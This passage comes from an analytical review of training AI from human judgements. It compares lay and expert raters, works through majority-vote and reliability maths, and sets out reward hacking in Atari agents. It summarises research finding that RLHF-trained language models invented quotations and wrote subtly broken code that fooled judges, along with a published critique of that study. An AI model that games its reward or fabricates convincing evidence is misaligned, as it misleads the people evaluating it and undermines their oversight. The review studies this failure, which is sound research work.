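| Ketel and colleagues: specialists' clip scores and their scores for full recordings | 0.76 | 77% |
| Ketel and colleagues: laypeople's clip scores and specialists' scores for full recordings | 0.19 | 56% |

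The specialists' clip scores matched the scores for the full recordings more closely than the laypeople's did. But there were only eight operations, so the true correlation could be anywhere between 0.12 and 0.95 for the specialists and between −0.59 and 0.79 for the laypeople. The same people also scored both the clips and the full recordings, so some of the match may come from their personal standards or from remembering a surgeon's work.

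The specialists' clip scores also failed a wider test of validity. Ketel and colleagues had made 36 predictions about how the scores should relate to the surgical team's experience, blood loss, operating time and the detailed checklist, and required at least 27 to hold. Only 20 held for the specialists' scores and five for the laypeople's. Both groups' scores were at most weakly related to experience.

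This test was harsh on the specialists in one respect, because the researchers had predicted a moderate correlation with blood loss, between −0.3 and −0.7, and counted anything stronger as a failure. Four of the specialists' 16 failures were correlations of about −0.8, while four of the laypeople's five successes were weaker correlations with blood loss. If the strong correlations counted as successes, the specialists would have 24, which is still too few. Ketel and colleagues suspect that the scale is too general for such a complex operation, though their design could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the clips.

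*Medical Students Cannot Assess Robotic Surgeons Performing Radical Prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2024) suggests that shortening the video is not the main problem. Fifty medical students and two surgeons rated the simulated prostate operations both in full and cut to five minutes. The surgeons could tell novices from experienced colleagues at either length, but the students could not. The students' agreement with the surgeons was somewhat better for full videos (0.29) than for short ones (−0.13).

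In *Concordance Between Expert and Nonexpert Ratings of Condensed Video-Based Trainee Operative Performance* (Scully, Deal and colleagues, 2020), 13 surgeons rated full and condensed videos of six operations. Scores differed little between the full and condensed videos, or between surgeons who were experts in evaluating trainees and those who were not. With so few videos, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that surgeons can judge from a well-chosen extract without special experience as assessors.

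The rating scale was probably part of the problem in the oesophagus study, but the laypeople's lack of knowledge seems to have mattered more. Surgeons watching the same short videos could make distinctions that laypeople and medical students missed. People who knew the operations had also chosen many of the extracts, for instance to show the critical part, whereas the 2017 program picked clips without information about which moments mattered.

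The surgical raters scored one video at a time. Comparing two videos side by side might make lay ratings more consistent, but it would not help a rater who sees no difference between two ways of holding tissue.

### Judging what an AI system writes

Laypeople can read a chatbot's reply more easily than they can follow an operation, but they can still miss things that a specialist would notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied replies to people in distress. They gave GPT-5.6 posts from Reddit in which people were venting or asking for advice, and had it answer with no special instruction, as a close friend, or as a licensed therapist. They distinguished three kinds of behaviour:

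- **Soothing:** comforting the person and treating their feelings as understandable.
- **Reframing:** offering another way to see the situation.
- **Endorsing:** agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame.

For example, "That sounds exhausting" soothes someone who has quarrelled with a friend, while "Your friend was clearly trying to humiliate you" endorses their account.

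In one experiment, 94 American adults each read a post and its three replies, and looked for these behaviours using a simplified version of the experts' rating guide. About three people rated each of the 90 replies. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the replies using the full guide. The table uses weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises near misses less than large disagreements. The table's last two columns cover only cases where both experts agreed that a behaviour was present or absent.

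| Behaviour | Agreement between the two experts | Agreement between lay and expert averages | Present, and lay majority said so | Absent, and lay majority said so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 60% | 86% |

For soothing and reframing, the lay raters fell well short of the experts' agreement with each other. For endorsing, they seem to match it, but this compares agreement between two averages with agreement between two individuals, and averaging removes some of the individual differences. The experts' figure is also very uncertain, with a margin from 0.04 to 0.64. The last two columns are more informative here, and show that the lay majority missed 12 of the 30 cases in which both experts saw endorsement.

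The lay raters also found all three versions about equally helpful, with the friend's replies averaging 2.87 out of 4 and the therapist's 2.78. But Chi and colleagues also had two other AI models rate nearly 9,000 replies, and by those ratings the friend agreed with the user's account of what had caused the problem 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did. Training a chatbot on such overall judgements would therefore do little to favour the therapist's approach.

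The experiment by Chi and colleagues shows that a reply's effect on a lay reader can be a poor guide to its content. They did not measure whether endorsing somebody's account harmed anyone, and endorsement can be right, for instance if the person really has been treated unfairly. Their raters were also reading about other people's problems.

Even specialists find long research reports harder to judge. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to rank AI-written reports answering 200 computer science questions. For each question, two experts ranked reports from three of six systems. Ranking each set took 45 to 50 minutes. The two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of the 600 resulting pairs of reports. The other 45% include pairs that only one expert called a tie, so the experts picked opposite winners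 less often than the figure suggests.

Some of the disagreements arose because the experts valued different qualities, not because they were careless. When they also rated particular qualities of the reports, one expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another's depended more on whether citations supported the claims. Agreement was much higher when Hwang and colleagues looked only at three systems of clearly different quality, which fits Olsen's explanation of why early surgical studies found laypeople so reliable.

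Hwang and colleagues also compared two levels of expertise. In one test, experts judged reports on questions in or near their field. In the other, they wrote the questions themselves, on topics they knew very well. An AI judge agreed with the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first test and 57.3% in the second. The difference could easily be chance, since the tests contained only 60 and 75 pairs, and they also used different questions.

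The researchers then showed the experts cases where the AI judge had disagreed with them about whether a passage was relevant. Experts who were only close to the field conceded to the AI more often, while those who had written the question more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. Thus even a doctorate in the right subject may not give a judge the knowledge needed to evaluate a specialised report. The study had no lay raters, but there is little reason to expect that they would do better.

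### What averaging can and cannot repair

The usual argument for crowds is that many poor judges can make one good judge. If $n$ judges decide independently, each with the same probability $p$ of being right, and $n$ is odd, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

This adds up the chances of every outcome in which more than half the judges are right.

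| Number of judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 31 | 87% | 13% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Combining several people's judgements improves accuracy only when those people are right more than half the time. A judge who guesses at random between two clips is right half the time, so judges who are right only 40% of the time are being misled by something, such as a surgeon's fast and confident movements.

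Whether a majority vote improves on a single judge depends on how often judges are right about each clip, not just on their average accuracy. Suppose half of the clips are easy and laypeople judge them correctly 90% of the time, while the other half require expert knowledge and laypeople judge them correctly only 30% of the time. A single judge is right 60% of the time overall. A majority vote of 31 judges is almost always right about the easy clips but right about only 1% of the hard ones, so it is right about half the time overall, which is worse than a single judge.

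In *Validity of Online Screening for Autism*, 54 paid workers watched ten videos and judged whether each showed autism. Workers were right about 7.5 of the ten on average, and the majority was right about eight. If each worker had independently had a 75% chance of being right about every video, the majority would have been right about any given video more than 99.9% of the time. Only 44% and 39% of the workers recognised autism in the two videos that the majority got wrong, so adding more workers of the same kind would have made the majority more likely to get them wrong. The majority was nearly wrong about a third video, which 49% of the workers wrongly labelled as autism.

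Averages of scores have the same weakness. If $\rho$ is the agreement between individual raters, the reliability of the average of $k$ raters is

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

In Chi and colleagues' experiment, agreement between individual lay raters about endorsement was only 0.08. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 30 such raters would have a reliability of 0.72. A second group of 30 would then give fairly similar averages, but neither group's averages would necessarily match an expert's. In the oesophagus study, over 30 people rated each clip, yet their averages had little relation to the specialists' scores.

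### Written criteria and brief training

One reply is that laypeople may not need an expert's whole education, only an expert's written instructions on what to look for. The 2017 contractors worked this way, and surgery provides another example. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder removal, the surgeon should clear away enough tissue to identify the structures correctly. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety. Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, found that laypeople and faculty surgeons agreed closely about whether the operator had achieved it. They consider it feasible to teach laypeople to identify low or average performers.

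Most of the surgeons with good technique in these videos had not achieved the complete view, so a crowd that rated only general skill would probably have approved of them. The criterion directed the raters to an important failing that skilful movement could easily have hidden.

The evidence is weaker for qualities that the rater cannot check by looking for one thing. *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance* (Deal, Scully and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which laypeople took a tutorial on two scales for rating trainees, one of which was for overall performance, and then rated condensed videos of 32 real operations. For keyhole surgery, the correlation between scores for technique and for overall performance was −0.06 among the laypeople and 0.93 among the supervising surgeons.

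These correlations show how each group's scores relate to each other, not how closely laypeople matched surgeons. The supervisors had also just taken part in the operation, and a general impression of the trainee may have influenced both their scores. But a correlation near zero suggests that the tutorial had not given laypeople a clear idea of how technique contributes to a good operation. Deal and colleagues conclude that crowds may be suitable for rating technique, while overall performance may need a supervisor who was there.

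In other studies, instruction left raters without much of the knowledge they needed. Chi and colleagues' raters missed 40% of the clear cases of endorsement, even with a description of endorsement in front of them. Ketel and colleagues' raters watched a training video that tested whether they could tell a good surgeon from a bad one, but the test used practice exercises because no examples of the real operation were available. Ketel and colleagues doubt that relatively short instructions could prepare anyone to score such complex surgery.

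More thorough training might improve the volunteers' ratings. In the Danish study, the surgeons had practice and discussion that the volunteers did not, so the gap between the groups reflects training in the rating scale as well as knowledge of surgery. Olsen and colleagues did not give the volunteers this training because crowds would not normally receive it. Some related knowledge was clearly not enough, though. Medical students did no better than chance at judging skill levels, and the 25 volunteers with a background in healthcare were slightly further from the surgeons' scores than the other volunteers.

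Brief instruction has therefore worked best where an expert can reduce the question to something visible, such as whether a robot is upright or whether a surgeon has exposed the right structures. It has not worked well for judging a complex operation as a whole or for noticing subtle endorsement in a sympathetic reply. Even where it works, the expert has to set the criteria in advance. A rule against using solvent on varnish would let a layperson catch the office robot's mistake, but only if someone had thought of the rule and the layperson could recognise varnish on video.

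## What happens when the agent is trained to please the judge

The fifth premise is that training does not lead the agent to exploit the judge's errors. A layperson who cannot recognise varnish on video will sometimes approve of a robot that is ruining a varnished table with solvent. If the robot uses solvent on one table in a hundred, the mistake does little harm. But if solvent also makes the table shinier, judges will prefer the clips in which the robot uses it, the reward model will score those clips higher, and training will make the robot use solvent on every table.

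An agent can score well without doing the task by exploiting the reward model, which it does by finding behaviour that the model scores highly but a person would reject on sight. It can also exploit the judge, by doing something that people wrongly approve of too. The difference matters because a judge can correct the reward model's mistakes, but the training loop has no way to correct the judge's own. Both are forms of reward hacking, which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), following Skalse and colleagues (2022), defines as a policy scoring well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

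### Errors that a person would notice

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the labels at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The agents did poorly, even though the labels were synthetic and the judge therefore made no mistakes. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

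According to the researchers, a reward model fitted to early clips alone captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained agent often misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned from its clips to penalise misses but not to reward scoring.

Labels collected later in training do not permanently correct a reward model either. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents that first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout training. They then froze the reward models from their best runs and used each to train a new agent from scratch.

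New agents trained on the finished, frozen reward model did not do significantly better than the original agents in any of the nine games, although a finished model should make a game easier to learn. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration. During training, the reward they earned from the model kept rising while their game scores fell sharply. The new agents had probably reached situations that the original agents never did, so no judge had compared clips of them.

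Fresh labels repair this failure because they cover what the agent is doing now. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random, so the more the agent uses a trick, the more often the judge can reject it. If the trick takes up 1% of the agent's time, only about 2% of pairs compare a clip with the trick to one without it. If it takes up half the agent's time, half the pairs do.

Suppose the reward model scores the trick 3 points above ordinary play. Assuming that 10% of answers are random, it predicts a 90.7% chance that the judge will prefer the trick. If the judge prefers ordinary play, the loss is 2.38, compared with 0.10 if the judge had preferred the trick. Fitting the model to this answer therefore lowers the trick's reward, and the agent drops the trick with further training.

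Ibarz and colleagues saw the same pattern. While judges kept adding labels, scores sometimes dipped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, but reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. The labels did not have to be immediate, since human judges added new ones about every six hours, in which time the agent took about 1.2 million steps.

Retraining the reward model may not fully stop the agent from exploiting it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations in which a "gold-standard" reward model stood in for a perfect judge. Retraining the ordinary reward model over several rounds reduced the damage from exploitation, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some of the problem remained.

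### Mislabelling and different goals

Ibarz and colleagues also trained agents on labels from contractors. These human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones. They worked better in BeamRider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. To explain the worse results, the researchers consider that the contractors may have picked the wrong clip by mistake, or may have had a goal that differed from the game's score. Outdated labels can't be the cause, because the contractors kept labelling throughout training.

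The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. To measure the effect, the researchers added random errors to synthetic labels at the same rates. These errors made little difference in most games but lowered performance considerably in Montezuma's Revenge, so mislabelling explains part of the poor result there.

The contractors' goals also differed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring points. Dropping the ball was therefore sometimes worthwhile for the agent, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

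The contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This trapped agents in repetitive and fruitless behaviour, when it should have encouraged exploration. Judges in the 2017 experiments had similarly favoured cars that were only catching up with others in Enduro, and there it helped. A judge's preference for signs of progress can therefore help or hinder, and predicting which takes some knowledge of the game.

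If the agent is meant to win, a judge who values hitting the ball is making a systematic error and will repeat it in every new batch of labels. It would not be an error if the agent were meant to produce long rallies, which some people might enjoy watching. More labels did help in Pong, where the agent scored significantly higher with 6,800 human labels than with half as many, so the judges' goals were not the only problem. As in 2017, each human result comes from a single run.

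### Training that makes errors harder to spot

In Atari, the game score reveals that something has gone wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks in which judges have to find the errors themselves. They distinguish three kinds of reward:

- **Oracle reward:** what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit.
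- **Human reward:** whether a person with limited time approves of the output.
- **Training reward:** an automatic stand-in for the human reward, usually a reward model.

If a model exploits only the training reward, people can reject the result. Exploiting the human reward is harder because the training program never uses it directly. To do so, the model must learn something from the training reward that also works on people it has never encountered.

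In one task, the model answered questions on a passage of about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Several people without a time limit had already established the right answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The problems had 34 tests on average, and a correct program had to pass every test for its problem.

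The researchers used two reward models for the questions. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

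The judges who then compared the models from before and after training were fairly skilled. For the questions, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, they hired ten computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All the judges had passed a practice round and earned more for correct verdicts, and none knew which model had produced an answer.

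After training, judges approved more of the model's answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
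| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how often the same judges will be wrong afterwards.

Error rates rose for most judges (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible judges cannot account for the result. The judges also did not put less effort into evaluating the trained model. They used the full three minutes for each question both before and after its training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

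Wen and colleagues also trained control models on the oracle reward. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the judges' approval of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the flawed training reward caused the harm, not reinforcement learning itself. It also shows that correct behaviour doesn't always look better to a judge. On the questions, the control model learned to pick right answers but not to argue for them, and judges often said they were unsure.

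### How wrong answers became convincing

Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. On a question about the effects of moving funds to open-access journals, which are free to read, it supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics. A judge agreed, citing the statistics. The untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or supported the other answer. It also tended to contradict itself, for example by starting in favour of answer A and ending in favour of B, which judges noticed easily. The trained model's arguments for its wrong answers were consistent, and its errors of reasoning were subtler.

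Judges mostly evaluated programs by writing tests for them. The untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, even though its training had not included those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program, but only the untrained model's program failed the judge's tests.

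Training also made the errors in the model's wrong programs harder to find. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges could not easily find the fault by following the code. They also contained fewer of the obvious slips that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Whether the training was a fair test

Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The effect could be weaker or stronger in larger models, because a more capable model can more easily earn approval by being right but can also produce a better argument when it is wrong.

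The programming reward was a simple rule, not a model fitted to human judgements. It gave full reward to any program that passed two easy tests, however many others it failed. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as that between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49). So it was a reasonable imitation of a judge who tests programs briefly, but a judge who also read the code might have penalised some programs that passed two easy tests and failed others.

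The most serious criticism comes from *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), which examined the code and found that during training, the reward models for the question task received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The models could not check an answer against the passage, so they could reward little except how plausible the argument sounded.

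The model being trained also received only the beginning of each passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, about 86% to 88% of these extracts contained too little information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless.

They then made the set-up more realistic by giving the full passage to both the reward model and the model being trained, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and changing the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. They call the missing passages bugs and conclude that Wen and colleagues' figures are probably much too high, although they accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead.

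A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes part of Wen and colleagues' reply. They argue that many developers shorten long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates real judges, who have no time to check a long text against every answer. That is a fair description of many judges, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour and the judges in their study had three minutes. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention that the passages were withheld. A person with three minutes can also look up a quotation, which these reward models could not do.

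The critique has limits too. Chandna and colleagues retrained only the version with the general reward model, and they did not repeat the human study. Their corrected model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. When they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages therefore cannot fully explain the original result.

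In the control run, Wen and colleagues trained the model on the oracle reward, and correctness rose. If that run used the same shortened passages, the model could learn to answer correctly more often despite the missing text, but training on the flawed reward did not teach it to.

Shortened inputs affect the programming experiment less. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The critics write in the forum version of their critique that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger of the two, although it is based on ten judges and a crude reward.

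The question experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. If the training reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model has little chance of being right, it learns to be convincing instead, and it convinces even people who have the passage in front of them. The experiments do not show how often ordinary training meets those conditions. But training on judgements of short clips often does, because the clip or camera view doesn't show, or the judge doesn't know, what separates good behaviour from bad.

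### Other evidence from language models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a similar gap between approval and quality. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became substantially more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with statements that are literally true). These measures of language do not establish how many people the responses would mislead.

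*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* finds a mild form of the problem in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted. It argues that only checking the references can show whether an answer is well sourced or just looks that way, and that people's preferences are usually collected without this check. The paper does not attribute the problem to RLHF alone, since the models had also gone through other kinds of training.

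Looking inside the model has not so far been a reliable alternative to checking its output. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. An earlier version had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. But the probe did little better than guessing on the wrong programs that resulted from RLHF.

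### Why more labels from the same judge do not help

The judge's next answer contradicts the reward model's prediction when the agent exploits the reward model, but confirms it when the agent exploits the judge. In the earlier example, the reward model scored a trick 3 points above ordinary play. If the judge also prefers the trick, the loss is only 0.10, so fitting barely changes the trick's reward. Even a thousand such answers would only make the reward model's prediction more confident.

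Wen and colleagues collected no fresh labels during training, but their results indicate what the labels would have contained. About half the answers to the questions were right. In that case, if $E$ is the judges' error rate,

$$\text{approval of right answers} - \text{approval of wrong answers} = 1 - 2E.$$

With the general reward model, judges approved right answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and 4 points more often afterwards. With the task-specific reward model, the difference went from 14 points to −17, so the judges ended up approving wrong answers more often than right ones. Refitting the reward models to these later verdicts would have taught the general one very little about correctness and trained the task-specific one to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

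These judges rated one answer at a time. They might have found it easier to compare a right and a wrong answer side by side, each with its own argument. A judge who learns that a model invents statistics may also start checking them, and Wen and colleagues call for more research on tools that help judges, such as automatic critiques and test generators. All of these change what the judge knows or sees, unlike asking the same person the same question again.

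If some of the training data has better judgements, it may help to label them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tested this on a model that wrongly agreed with people in 47.4% of cases. Ordinary training on a flawed reward left the rate at 47.9%. Training the model with labels for how strict each evaluator was, then asking it for answers suited to a strict one, reduced the rate to 21.6% on average. But the results varied widely, and in three of the nine runs the model kept its habit of wrongly agreeing.

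### How the failure would show

During training, developers can tell which error an agent is exploiting by tracking the predicted reward, the approval of the usual judges, and the quality of a sample of outputs that an expert has checked thoroughly.

| Predicted reward | Judges' approval | Expert-checked quality | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Training is working |
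| Rises | Does not rise | Does not rise | The agent exploits the reward model |
| Rises | Rises | Does not rise | The agent exploits the judge |

Without the expert's sample, an agent that exploits the judge looks the same as one that succeeds. Wen and colleagues point out that developers who look through a few outputs themselves may not notice the difference either, because the same errors can mislead them. The check therefore has to use information that the agent's output cannot influence, such as a full set of tests, the original passage or a measurement of whether the robot is holding the ball. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, measures how often a model agrees with a false belief implied by the user's prompt, which requires someone to know beforehand which beliefs are false.

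A small sample can reveal only a large gap. If an expert checks 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after, and about half are correct, the margin of error on the change is about 14 percentage points, which is roughly as large as the rise in approval in the programming experiment. With 400 of each, it is about 7 points. Developers would also have to keep most of the expert's verdicts out of the training data, because an agent trained on them could learn to satisfy the expert's check too.

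## How few judgements are enough

An expert needs minutes to check an agent's log, its references or the underside of a varnished table, while a contractor in 2017 needed seconds per judgement. Whether anyone can afford the expert's time depends on the last premise, that an agent can learn from a number of judgements small enough to collect. Researchers use the term feedback efficiency for how well an agent performs with a given amount of human judgement.

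### Labels, hours and share of experience

Researchers usually measure human feedback by the number of labels, such as the 5,500 comparisons per Atari game or the 700 per robot task in 2017. Labels are easy to count, but a four-second glance and a ten-minute inspection each count as one. The time people spend judging is a better measure of effort, and the share of the agent's experience that anyone saw is a better guide to what the judges could have missed.

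For Atari, each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, and the agent trained for 50 million steps:

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%.$$

At 15 steps per second, the whole run amounts to about 926 hours of play, while the judges worked for five or six hours. The method was practical only because it took so little of the judges' time, but they therefore saw just 0.55% of what the agent did.

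Christiano and colleagues report in a footnote that about 5,000 labels for one Atari run took five hours and cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. That is right for judges on the minimum wage, since eliminating labels entirely would only have reduced the bill from $61 to $25. But if each answer took ten minutes of a specialist's time at $100 an hour, 5,500 answers would cost about $92,000, and halving their number would save more than a thousand times the cost of the computing.

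### Choosing which pairs to show

Many comparisons teach the reward model almost nothing because it could already predict the answer. The 2017 program therefore drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed the judge the pairs on which its three reward models disagreed most.

Suppose the three models give the left clip chances of winning of 90%, 50% and 10%. At least one model is badly wrong, and the judge's answer will help to show which. If all three predict 50%, the clips may be equally good, and the judge will probably call a tie. Measuring how much the models disagree distinguishes these cases, but looking only for predictions near 50% may not.

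The benefit varied by task. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and report that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) tested choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed and choosing pairs with predictions near 50%. Both methods beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot, but neither helped on two simpler robots. On the robot-arm tasks, they made little difference to closing a drawer or opening a window but generally helped on the harder tasks. A program answered all the questions in these tests, so no pair was confusing to judge. People may find it hard to judge pairs on which the reward models disagree, in which case some of the gain would disappear.

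The timing of the labels matters too. In the Atari runs, the planned rate of labelling fell by half after the first five million steps and kept falling. On that schedule, about 29% of the labels after the initial 500 came in the first tenth of training. The reward model also trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, to keep up with the agent's new behaviour, so by the end of a full run it had stopped using the first 2,500. Discarding almost half the labels is tolerable when each costs less than a cent, but it would make little sense if they came from an expert.

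### Making more use of each answer

PEBBLE, the method that Lee and colleagues introduced, changes what the agent does before and between the questions.

1. Before anyone judges anything, the agent explores for 10,000 steps. It earns an internal reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited.
2. The program shows the judge pairs of clips and fits a reward model to the answers, as in the 2017 method.
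3. The program uses the updated reward model to recalculate the reward for every step the agent has ever taken. The agent then trains on this whole store of experience.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the labels run out.

The internal reward in the first step is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s_t$ in the store. The further away that neighbour is, the more unusual the state. Without this stage, the first clips show a robot twitching on the floor, and judges have little to choose between. With it, the clips show a wider range of movement, and the first answers say more about what the judge wants.

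The third step, relabelling, updates the rewards stored with the agent's past experience without requiring more human judgements. The 2017 algorithms learned from the agent's recent behaviour and then discarded it. Other algorithms can reuse old experience, but its rewards come from an outdated reward model. If a robot pushed off well with one leg before the judges had shown that they liked this, the stored reward would be too low until it was relabelled.

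Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks with synthetic labels. With 1,400 labels, it did as well as an agent trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. Even with 2,100 labels, their updated version of the 2017 method did worse than an agent trained on the true reward with that method's learning algorithm. On the four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance considerably and exploration improved it further.

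Far fewer human labels were enough. A hopping robot learned to do a backflip from 50 answers, and a cart learned to swing a pole from another 50. It took 200 to train a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. A two-legged robot trained on the official reward had earned top scores by walking on one leg, but it learned to walk on both when trained with 200 human answers.

The number of labels used to teach a backflip fell from 900 in 2017 to 50, and the method probably accounts for some of that 18-fold drop. How much is unclear, because the two teams used robots from different collections of test tasks and a backflip has no official score for comparing the results. The judges were again the authors, who knew what they wanted and how the method worked. So 50 is a fair estimate of what a well-informed judge needs for a behaviour that shows in a one-second clip. It is weak evidence of how many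 labels would be needed from a novice, or for a behaviour whose faults are hard to see.

Harder tasks also needed far more judgements. For the robot arm, Lee and colleagues allowed between 2,500 and 10,000 synthetic labels on four tasks, and up to 50,000 for opening a drawer or sweeping an object into a hole. Giving 50,000 answers at four seconds each would take a person about 56 hours. The number of judgements an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and the smallest figures come from the simplest behaviours.

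### Asking for the reason as well

A comparison gives about one bit of information, although the judge usually knows why one clip was better. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of routes that a simulated vehicle had taken over rough ground. People chose the better route and marked their reasons from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". If the list has three reasons, these marks add at most three more bits to each answer.

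The reward model predicts which route the person preferred, as usual, but also which reasons the person marked. Both predictions use the same internal layer of the network, so learning to predict "safe clearance" should push the network to represent the distance to obstacles. The researchers also tried regularisation, which needs no extra human effort and penalises rewards that are very large or that jump from one step to the next.

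The vehicle learned from the task's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. Three annotators then compared routes without knowing which version had produced them.

| The reward model learned from | Reached the goal, weight 0.1 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.1 | Reached the goal, weight 0.2 | Preferred by annotators, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
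| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Reasons clearly helped a reward model that otherwise learned only from choices. The free penalty helped at least as much, and adding reasons to it brought no consistent further improvement. With the weight at 0.2, reasons were associated with a lower success rate but also with more distance from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation alone is a strong alternative.

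Every version used the same 350 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels the reasons could replace. It also doesn't show how long people took to mark the reasons. I still wouldn't dismiss the idea, because a few measurements of the route could already express the reasons used here. An expert may have a reason that choices alone would be slow to reveal, such as that the solvent damages varnish, but someone would first have to add it to the list of reasons.

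### AI models as judges

Another way to reduce the number of human judgements needed is to use a language model's judgements instead. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, developers now use these to compare models, train reward models and filter training data.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to pairs of clips of simulated robots, with no human labels.

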